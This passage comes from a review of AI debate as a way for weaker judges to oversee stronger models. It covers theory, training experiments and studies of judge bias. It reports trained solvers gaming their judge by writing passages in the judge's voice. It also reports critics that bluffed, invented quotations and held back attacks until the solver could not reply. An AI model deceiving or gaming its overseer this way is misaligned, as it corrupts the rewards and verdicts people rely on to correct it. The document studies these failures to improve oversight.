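3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 3 and 4 until the subclaims are simple enough for a person to judge.
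6. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the last subclaim she picked is too low, too high or about right, and a human judge rules on it.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Her average rewards are:

opening reward = weight × Bob's probability for her answer

reward for each breakdown = weight × direction × (new probability − old probability)

reward at the human check = direction × (verdict − Bob's probability)

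The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The old probability is Bob's estimate for the claim, and the new probability is the one his estimates for its subclaims imply. The verdict is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 if not. Alice therefore earns reward by predicting which way Bob's estimates are wrong.

The weights depend on how stable the argument is, which the paper measures with a number, ρ (rho). If Bob's estimate for each subclaim is off by at most ε, his probability for the main claim is off by at most ρ × ε. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of published studies support. With 12 studies, 8 of them favourable, Bob has to discredit 2 of the 8 to remove the majority. If he won't say which 2, he has to give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all of its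 100 steps, he only has to give each step a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

Each stage of the debate has ρ times the weight of the stage before it. With ρ = 4 and one breakdown, the weights are 1/16 for the opening, 1/4 for the breakdown and 1 for the human check. The table shows what Alice earns when her claim is true and she always picks the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from the truth.

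| Alice's claim | Bob's estimates | Opening | Breakdown | Human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies support the drug | 100%, then 100% for each favourable study | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Most studies support the drug | 20%, then 100% for each favourable study | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Most studies support the drug | 20%, then 80% for each favourable study | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2125 |
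| A 100-step proof is correct | 20%, then 99.2% for each step | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.0205 |

If Bob doubts the majority of studies, he avoids losing 0.05 at the opening but loses 0.20 later, either at the breakdown if he changes his mind or at the human check if he doesn't. But when the claim is a correct 100-step proof, he can spread his doubt across so many steps that he loses only 0.008, so he does better by doubting the proof than by being honest about it.

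Suppose Alice's claim is false, and her 100-step argument contains one error that neither of them can find. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and each step 99%, and says that exactly one step is wrong. Alice earns nothing at the opening, and nothing at the breakdown because Bob's estimates are consistent. If she picks a step and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. In an ordinary debate where Bob had to pick one step to attack, she would win 99 times out of 100.

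### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. In the first, if Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can earn at least (1/ρ)^(d+1) on average whatever Bob does, where d is the number of breakdowns. In the example above, this minimum is 1/16.

In the second part, Alice can use any strategy, including obfuscation. For each strategy, Bob has a response that limits her average reward to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. So Alice does best by answering almost every question correctly, provided that stable arguments are available, she commits to a strategy, and Bob makes nearly the best possible response to it.

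Bob only has to estimate each step well enough that Alice, on average, can't tell his estimates from the truth. The proof constructs these estimates by starting with equal probabilities and adjusting them whenever Alice's strategy can detect a difference. Nobody could run this procedure, because it requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him.

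The paper describes Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's, since he can use whatever she can work out. This is easiest if both are copies of one model. However, the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each breakdown. With 12 studies, that factor alone is about 69 billion, so a practical debate would need far fewer subclaims at a time.

The guarantee also covers only average rewards over many questions, so a single debate can still reward a wrong answer. It depends on the human judge ruling correctly on the final subclaim, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work.

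Alice may know the right answer but have no stable argument for it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect the protocol to return no answer in such cases. They therefore see instability as reducing the protocol's usefulness rather than its safety.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making a fragile argument stable by finding several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. If five independent pieces are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time, but if all five repeat the same source, the majority is right only 90% of the time. The method's safety therefore depends on the evidence being independent. The protocol doesn't check this, so a developer who relies on voting needs some other way to establish it.

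A developer could also set ρ high enough to allow fragile arguments, but the reward for a correct answer would then be much smaller. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d. With three breakdowns into 12 subclaims each, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4. If every subclaim is essential, ρ is 12 and the number is about 1,728, so for fragile arguments the protocol is no more efficient than the method Barnes and Christiano described, in which an opponent attacks subclaims at random.

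### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play Alice and Bob on questions about long reading passages, with a stronger model in place of the human judge. Neither player clearly improved. With a 1-billion-parameter model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice hardly changed from the untrained version. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In one debate, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

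Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because models may not be able to learn from incentives that work in theory. That may be true, but models this small could have failed simply because they couldn't break down a claim sensibly. Guan and Hou list model size and shallow debates among the study's limitations. They also trained Bob to match the judge's labels instead of using the protocol's payments, and they included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They don't consider the result a refutation, and it provides little evidence about whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

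### Right conclusions with fragile arguments

The only available argument for a correct conclusion may have a flaw that nobody can locate. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write an argument that would let a layperson verify it with the same confidence. Such an argument would have to include all the steps that experts replace with concepts that experience has shown to work.

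An AI system could be in the same position. As Barnes explained to Filan, a model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to report how well it worked on each half of the training data, then on smaller and smaller parts. It probably hasn't stored that information.

An overseer with an answer key can reward the conclusion anyway. Without one, the overseer can sometimes ask for a different argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean for mathematical claims, because a program can check every step, however fragile the argument is. For code, Alice could provide many tests, so that her case still holds if any one of them is in doubt.

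If no more robust argument for the conclusion exists, the overseer has no good reason to accept it, but the argument's fragility isn't evidence that the conclusion is false. Giving the conclusion the same reward as a wrong answer would teach the model to avoid true conclusions that are hard to defend. Leaving such questions out of training avoids this, but then the model gets no feedback on them. That could be a serious gap, because Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to check.

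## What debaters learn when the judge rules on the final answer

Guan and Hou's models hardly learned to play the prover-estimator game, but training has gone better with a simpler debate of one solution, one critique and one verdict. Kenton and colleagues trained a model this way at Google DeepMind and published the results in August 2026. Their judge assesses only the final answer, so a solver that reaches the right answer through a bad step should win.

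### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

The experiment used competition mathematics problems, half for training and half for testing. One model, in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver and the critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout training. At the start, the trained model was slightly worse at the problems than the judge, but it soon became better.

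In each debate, the solver thinks privately and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic reads the solution, also thinks privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the training run. The judge reads both and picks a winner. It does this eight times independently, and r is the share of the eight verdicts that favour the solver:

solver's reward = r

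critic's reward = 1 − r

If the solver wins six of the eight verdicts, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A critic that exceeds the word limit loses some of its reward.

The final-answer rule has one exception. The judge must reject a solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, because the solver might have made the result up. The solver is also told that both its reasoning and its answer matter to the judge. So it has some reason to argue well, even though the verdict is supposed to depend on the answer.

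### What adding a critic changed

For comparison, the researchers also trained the solver with the judge but no critic, and with an answer key instead of a judge. The table shows the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on new problems.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain is only two percentage points, and the 45% is rough because it relies on a single training run with the answer key. The researchers calculated a 99.9% chance that the peak is really higher with a critic, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

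The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. With a critic, the solver stayed near its peak accuracy as training continued, while the solver without one became less accurate even as its reward kept rising. This matters because an overseer without an answer key can't measure accuracy and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The judge's reliability followed the same pattern. The researchers measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which can be written as:

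MCC = (right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) / √(accepted × rejected × right × wrong)

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a judge who accepted every answer with no detected flaw would accept 42 of the 60 right answers and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.59. A judge who accepted nearly everything would score close to 0, despite being right about 60% of the time. In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

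The solver without a critic had learned to exploit the judge by using authoritative language, taking shortcuts, and writing passages in the voice of the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such passages. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. The solver saw that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives 2^7, or 128, possible sets. It then assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, and the judge accepted its answer of 128. But letter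 9 might already be finished, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, so the correct total is 704.

Tricks like these also spread easily to new problems. With a judge, the solver's reward was almost as high on new problems as on training problems, while the gap was much larger with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick that works on a few training problems could soon appear on every problem.

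### Wrong at step four, right at the end

The researchers discuss a drawback of the final-answer rule among the limitations of their work. Suppose a solver has to find the last digit of 7^10 and does so in ten steps, multiplying by 7 each time. The first three steps give 7, 49 and 343. At step four, the solver writes 2,411 instead of 2,401. It then multiplies correctly six more times, reaches 283,651,739, and gives the correct answer, 9.

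The true value of 7^10 is 282,475,249, which also ends in 9. The slip changed the tens digit, and the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied.

The critic objects that 343 × 7 is 2,401. A judge who rules on the argument can confirm this with one multiplication and reject the solution. A judge who rules on the answer can no longer rely on the solver's 9, so it has to work out steps four to ten itself or notice that only the last digits matter. If the judge gets each multiplication right 95% of the time, it has a 95% chance of checking the objection correctly but only a 70% chance of getting all seven multiplications right.

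The judge can't tell from the objection alone which way to rule. If the question had asked for the last two digits, the same solution would have given 39 instead of the correct 49. The critic could make the same objection, and in that case the critic should win.

Kenton and colleagues note that debate loses some of its theoretical advantage when the judge has to derive the answer independently. Under the final-answer rule, the judge can't decide the debate by settling one small claim, and must instead solve a problem that may be too hard for it.

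The judge may treat a confirmed error as proof that the answer is wrong. In one published transcript, the solver had to find the smallest value of a product of two sums. It found a lower limit for one of the sums, assumed that the sum could reach this limit, and got an answer of about 15.86. The critic pointed out that no allowed values reach the limit. The judge confirmed this and tried at length to find the true minimum. It solved the equation for the case where two of the three ratios in the sum are equal, which is where the minimum lies, but stopped before reaching the answer, 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. It ruled for the critic, reasoning that one wrong step made the whole solution wrong.

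The verdict was correct, and in this problem the flaw shows that the solver's answer is too low. But by the same reasoning, the judge would also reject the 9 in the last-digit example. A judge told to rule on the answer can therefore end up ruling on the argument, especially when the answer is hard to work out.

The same difficulty may limit how much a good critic can help. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to train critics. A critic rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do this fairly well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent or too hard to change. They also think it is harder to make a judge recognise the true solution than to point out a mistake.

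### What critics learned

In some runs, the critic's instructions were to be an "honest broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. In another, they were to make the strongest case against the solution. The difference in behavior disappeared during training. Critics often conceded at first but rarely by the end, because a critic who confirms a correct solution helps the solver win and loses reward.

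Trained critics relied on two main strategies. They pointed out steps the solver had really skipped or claims it hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing. They also quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers, which sometimes won them a few of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority.

Neither strategy necessarily addresses whether the final answer is correct, since a solver can skip a step and still be right. But objecting to the skipped step gives the solver a reason to write it out, as strict grading does.

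The judge did reject some baseless objections. In one debate, the solver had to find every x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and correctly answered 64 and 1/4. It separately checked the case where the first term is zero, and the critic called this check inconsistent with the rest of the solution. The judge went through the algebra, found nothing wrong and ruled for the solver.

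Critics did much more damage without a word limit. In early experiments, their critiques grew longer and they soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though at 150 words critics became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error. The researchers expect critics to overwhelm current judges unless the rules restrain them.

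With a weaker judge, critics turned to bluffing. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Critics then invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed them. This agrees with *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which found that in debates without training, a critic helps only if the judge checks its claims instead of trusting them.

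When the solver could reply, accuracy under the weak judge rose almost to the level reached under the normal judge without a rebuttal. The solver's rebuttals also became more emphatic and accusatory, but the judge went back to considering the mathematics. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

In another experiment, the researchers instructed the solver to give convincing wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The solver learned to ignore its instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, presumably because right answers are easier to defend. With the weak judge, however, the critic kept inventing errors despite training.

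### Critics who demand a complete proof

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment from July 2026 that had a similar design, but whose judge became less reliable. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and its main judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The experiment tested a short debate, with a solution and a critique, and a longer one in which the solver replied and the critic spoke last. It compared both with an answer key and with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer unopposed.

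With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate produced more accurate solvers than consultancy did, but less accurate ones than training with the answer key did. When the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters, the methods did about equally well. That judge distinguished right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its rulings.

In the longer debates, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Its agreement with the answer key fell sharply after about 50 training steps with Llama, and more gradually with Qwen. The critics had learned to attack every solution in strong, emotive language, often for lacking a complete proof. This criticism was spurious because a MATH problem requires only a correct answer. Critics also learned to agree with the solver at first and attack only in the final turn, when the solver could no longer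 reply.

The solver's accuracy kept rising anyway, and an invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose 70% of the solver's answers are right. Without a harsh critic, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so 81% of its verdicts are correct. With a harsh critic, it accepts 50% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so only 62% of its verdicts are correct. The solver loses more debates, but a right answer is still more likely to win than a wrong one, and by the earlier formula for grading errors, the strength of the training signal falls only from 0.5 to 0.4.

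The researchers blamed the spurious critiques on the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection, has no incentive to be honest, and speaks last. They suggested penalizing a critic when the solver can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. The first idea resembles rewarding critics only for real errors, and both would need someone to decide which errors are real.

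They also warned against reading much into the accuracy gains. Each result came from a single run, they had put more work into the instructions for debate than for consultancy, and they hadn't tested whether a critic that didn't learn would have done as well. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly mastered MATH before training. They think this led the other team to limit each turn to 768 tokens, which made the task artificially hard.

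The judges' instructions may explain part of the difference between the experiments. The DeepMind judge had to rule on the final answer, so it had grounds to dismiss a complaint about an incomplete proof. The other judge had to assess whether the whole solution was valid, which made that complaint more relevant. However, the experiments also differed in their models, problems, word limits and number of turns, and nobody has varied the instruction alone.

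### Picking the best of many samples

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied similar debates without training any models. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question takes about 52,500 calls to the model and costs about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate by answering "yes" or "no", and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score.

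They imitated training by selecting the samples that scored well, a method called best-of-n. For each question, it amounts to drawing n solutions at random and keeping the one the judge likes most. If the 50 solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to 50 (best), the solution with rank k is chosen with probability:

(k/50)^n − ((k − 1)/50)^n

The top solution has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The researchers selected critiques the same way, except that the best critique is the one that lowers the solver's score the most.

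The experiments used 28 questions from three sets: programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. Without a critic, stronger selection made solutions to the programming and Lean questions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic counteracted this. A rebuttal helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but made results worse on the Lean proofs.

Optimising the critic by selecting its most damaging critiques made no clear difference to the solver's accuracy. A follow-up analysis suggests that averaging the judge's score over many critiques helped more than finding the harshest one. The study had too few questions to rule out a small benefit or a small harm from stronger critics.

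This seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary tests, in which critics that didn't learn during training were no better than no critic. The researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. But best-of-n chooses among answers to one question at a time, whereas a solver in training can learn a trick that works against a fixed critic on every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this.

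One of its examples shows how a critic can win for a partly wrong reason. The programming problem concerns a star-shaped network with N arms, each M steps long. A walker starts in the centre and moves at random, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves the walker needs to visit every point. The solver guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) because it gave the right answer, 20, for the one sample case, which had two arms of length 2.

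A weak critique used the case of two arms of length 1, for which the formula gives 6, and wrongly calculated that 6 was correct. The judge gave the solver a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique used the same case, said the correct value was 4, and reduced the solver's chance to zero. The correct value is actually 5. The first move always reaches one end, and reaching the other takes four more moves on average, because each attempt takes two moves and succeeds half the time.

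The stronger critique was therefore right that the formula fails on this case but wrong about the value. A judge ruling on the final answer should still side with the critic, because the program is wrong. An overseer who also checked the critic's reasons would have to decide whether a real counterexample with a mistaken calculation deserves full reward.

### Does it matter if the judge rejects sound work?

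Kenton and colleagues argue that a harsh critic is mostly acceptable. As in Irving and colleagues' design, only the solver's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whether or not it is true. Even if the critic lies, the debate works as intended as long as the solver's answers become more correct. Rejecting some sound solutions is then a form of caution, because the solver has to be overwhelmingly convincing to win.

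Arcadia Alignment makes the related point that the solver can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's verdicts are informative on average.

However, an average can hide a problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, two of each kind in the table, and the judge votes eight times on each attempt. A harsh critic has made the judge suspicious of short solutions, even correct ones. The advantages are calculated as in the earlier examples.

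| Attempt | Votes for the solver | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, every step written out | 6 of 8 | +1.43 |
| Right, short | 2 of 8 | −0.65 |
| Wrong, polished | 4 of 8 | +0.39 |
| Wrong, careless | 1 of 8 | −1.17 |

Right answers get an average advantage of +0.39 and wrong ones −0.39, so accuracy should rise at first. But training also discourages short right answers and encourages polished wrong ones. As the model learns to polish all its attempts, it will mostly produce the first and third kinds, which are only two votes apart. If critics then learn to take two more votes from the sound solutions, verdicts will no longer favour right answers, and if they take three, training will favour wrong ones.

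Neither training experiment showed this happening. Accuracy held steady in one and was still rising in the other. But both used mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could see that the solver was improving. On tasks without an answer key, an overseer would see only the rewards, which don't show whether the judge is rejecting right or wrong answers. The overseer could mix in some questions with trusted answers and track how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers to them, though the judge might behave differently on the other questions.

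The critic's conduct also matters more if developers use debates after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a developer could sometimes run a full debate on a finished system's output to catch bad behavior. A critic that attacks everything would be of little use for this unless the judge could check its objections, because it would object to good and bad work alike.

The solver and critic in their experiment were also the same model, so training rewarded one set of weights for both correct solutions and successful bluffs. The solutions written late in debate training didn't contain the impersonations that appeared without a critic, which is some evidence that habits learned as the critic didn't carry over to the solver. But the researchers note that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. Separate models would avoid this but take twice as much memory.

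## How well judges separate the argument from the conclusion

A scoring rule works only if the judge can follow it. A judge told to grade the argument should give the same grade whether or not the conclusion seems plausible, and one told to grade the conclusion should ignore harmless errors in the argument. Psychologists have tested whether people can judge an argument and its conclusion separately, and found that they often can't.

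### Believable conclusions

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, had 24 students read four short passages on topics such as police dogs and smoking. After each one, the students had to say whether a particular conclusion followed, assuming that everything in the passage was true. Without the surrounding text, two of the arguments ran roughly like this:

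- No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The first argument is valid, but the second is invalid because its premises could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. Its conclusion is still easy to believe, since everyone can think of something else addictive. Other arguments swapped the terms to reach the conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people doubt. The table shows how often the students accepted each type of argument, in percent.

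| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92 | 46 |
| Invalid argument | 92 | 8 |

This tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true is called belief bias. When the conclusion was believable, validity made no difference to the verdicts. If an overseer used these verdicts to reward valid arguments, the training signal would have a strength of 0 for believable conclusions and 0.38 for unbelievable ones, according to the earlier formula for grading errors.

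Each student judged only one argument of each type, so one student accounts for about four percentage points. But two larger experiments in the same paper found a similar pattern. In one, some of the 64 students saw the premises without the distracting passage, and the bias remained. In the other, the researchers stressed logic more and twice told 32 students to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the information given. The students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 6% of those with unbelievable ones.

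*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues) describes two explanations of belief bias. According to the selective scrutiny account, people check the logic only when they find the conclusion hard to believe. According to the misinterpreted necessity account, they don't understand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so they may accept one that the premises merely allow. The difference matters to an overseer because clearer instructions might correct a misunderstanding but won't do much for a judge that doesn't check the logic when it agrees with the conclusion.

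Everyday arguments seem to produce the same effect. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) report that when people judge how good such an argument is, their prior beliefs influence them more than its actual quality does.

Belief bias does less harm when the judge is supposed to rule on the conclusion and the judge's beliefs are mostly correct. But an overseer needs help most on questions where the judge's beliefs are unreliable, and on those questions a biased judge rewards models for telling it what it already thinks.

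### Belief bias in language models

Recent tests suggest that most language models share this bias, as might be expected from their training on human writing. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) labels each argument for whether its conclusion follows and whether that conclusion is believable. Most of the models it tested did better when the two labels agreed. Unlike people, though, the models were better at judging logical form than plausibility.

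*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), which presents a set of Japanese syllogisms whose conclusions conflict with common beliefs, raises the possibility that training on human preferences reinforces the bias toward believable conclusions. If so, the training that makes a model agreeable could also make it worse at judging arguments. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) looks for the cause in how models represent validity and plausibility internally.

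Syllogisms are much simpler than the arguments an overseer has to grade. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues) used more than 600 annotated debate speeches to test whether models can judge the quality of an argument, including its strength, relevance and organisation. Larger models came close to individual human judgements in some respects, but their overall pattern of judging differed substantially from people's. Debate speeches test the skill that argument-based rewards depend on more directly than syllogisms do, though this study measures agreement with human opinion, which has its own biases.

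### Decisions that turned out well

An answer key can cause a similar problem. A judge who knows that an answer is right may think better of the reasoning behind it, just as people tend to think better of a decision that turned out well.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him working. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

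Across all matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave higher ratings after good outcomes. All four students who believed they had ignored the outcomes also gave higher ratings after good ones, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey repeated the test with simple gambles and a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Choosing the gamble received an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he turned it down. Taking the $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

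The medical experiment used only twenty students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings. They also changed the design so that participants no longer rated both versions of the same case.

Judging a decision partly by its outcome can be reasonable because, as Baron and Hershey point out, the outcome can reveal something about what the decision maker knew. Likewise, a judge who can't follow a step in a proof has some reason to trust that step more if the answer is right. But this inference fails when a flawed argument reaches a right answer, and those are the only cases where checking the reasoning behind a right answer makes a difference.

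As a precaution, the judge can grade the argument before seeing the answer key. Withholding the key should do little harm to the grading, since Yeadon and colleagues found no evidence that it helped their monitors find flawed reasoning behind right answers. This is harder when the judge needs a full reference solution, which greatly helped Lu and colleagues' judge but also reveals the answer.

### What the early debate experiments measured

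If a judge can't assess an argument alone, an opponent might help by pointing out its flaws. The best-known experiments on this tested whether judges picked the right answer.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about stories that the judge couldn't read in full. Human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The researchers attributed 46% of the judges' errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52% of those in consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

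In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% without a debate to 88% with one, and model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

In both experiments, the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, so they had useful information to give it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with letting a weaker model answer questions directly. Debate did better when the debaters had a hidden text, but results were mixed when they didn't. When the models could choose which answer to defend, wrong answers convinced the judge less often in debates than in consultancies.

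These scores are weak evidence of whether judges recognised good arguments. A judge can pick the right answer because it already believed it, or because one verified quotation settled the question. The errors that Michael and colleagues attributed to honest debaters are also ambiguous. If the honest debater argues badly and loses, the experiment counts the ruling as an error, but the same ruling might have been correct if the judge had been told to reward the better argument.

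### Measuring what the judge believed first

A judge's accuracy after a debate also doesn't show how much the debate contributed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges with strong prior beliefs about Covid-19 and climate change, some mainstream and some sceptical. Debate led to better judgements than consultancy did. Model judges given human-like personas were more accurate than the human judges or models without personas.

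Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar subjects in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and asked judges for their answers before and after each debate. The researchers wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the first statement said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The second said that the country supported exploratory research but concluded such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked is more likely to choose the second statement, which is false.

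Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Each human judge saw only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence the result. Of 92 judges, 38 (41.3%) chose the right statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did after it. Nineteen changed from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong.

After the debates, 35% of the judges who started out wrong changed their answers, compared with 11% of those who started out right. If the judges had been guessing again, the two rates should have been about the same, so the debates must have conveyed something useful. But the final accuracy was only 57.6%, and with 92 judges the uncertainty range is about 47% to 67%, so the judges may have been no better than chance even after the debate.

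Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Among 80 judges, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. After debates, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

Model judges' results varied widely. The table shows percent accuracy for judges that the researchers hadn't instructed to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
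|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for the human judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The first column shows that people gained 16 points and Claude Sonnet 4 probably lost some. Claude's score in the last column is higher because of what it already knew, which wouldn't help on questions beyond its knowledge. Reading only that column would therefore give the false impression that debate works much better with Claude as the judge than with people.

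Prior beliefs also affect how a judge reads a debate. Among people who started with the wrong general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never worked, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among those with the right belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own. The first group gained more but still ended below chance, so an overseer who recruited judges only from that group would reward wrong answers more often than right ones.

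Carro and colleagues also gave model judges a right or wrong general belief in their instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate moved judges slightly further towards the belief they had been given. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among those given the right belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those given the wrong one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised the accuracy of judges given the wrong belief from 3.5% to 20.2%. This setup only roughly imitates real belief, because the judges were instructed both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason.

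The researchers also grouped human judges in threes and weighted their votes by confidence. The accuracy of these panels rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Panels of models gained no significant accuracy from voting. When copies of Claude discussed their verdicts, those in the minority often switched to the majority's verdict, whether or not it was right.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack. The model judges probably knew most of the facts already. Like the earlier experiments, this one asked judges to choose a statement, not to assess the arguments. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

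### When a critic helps a weaker judge

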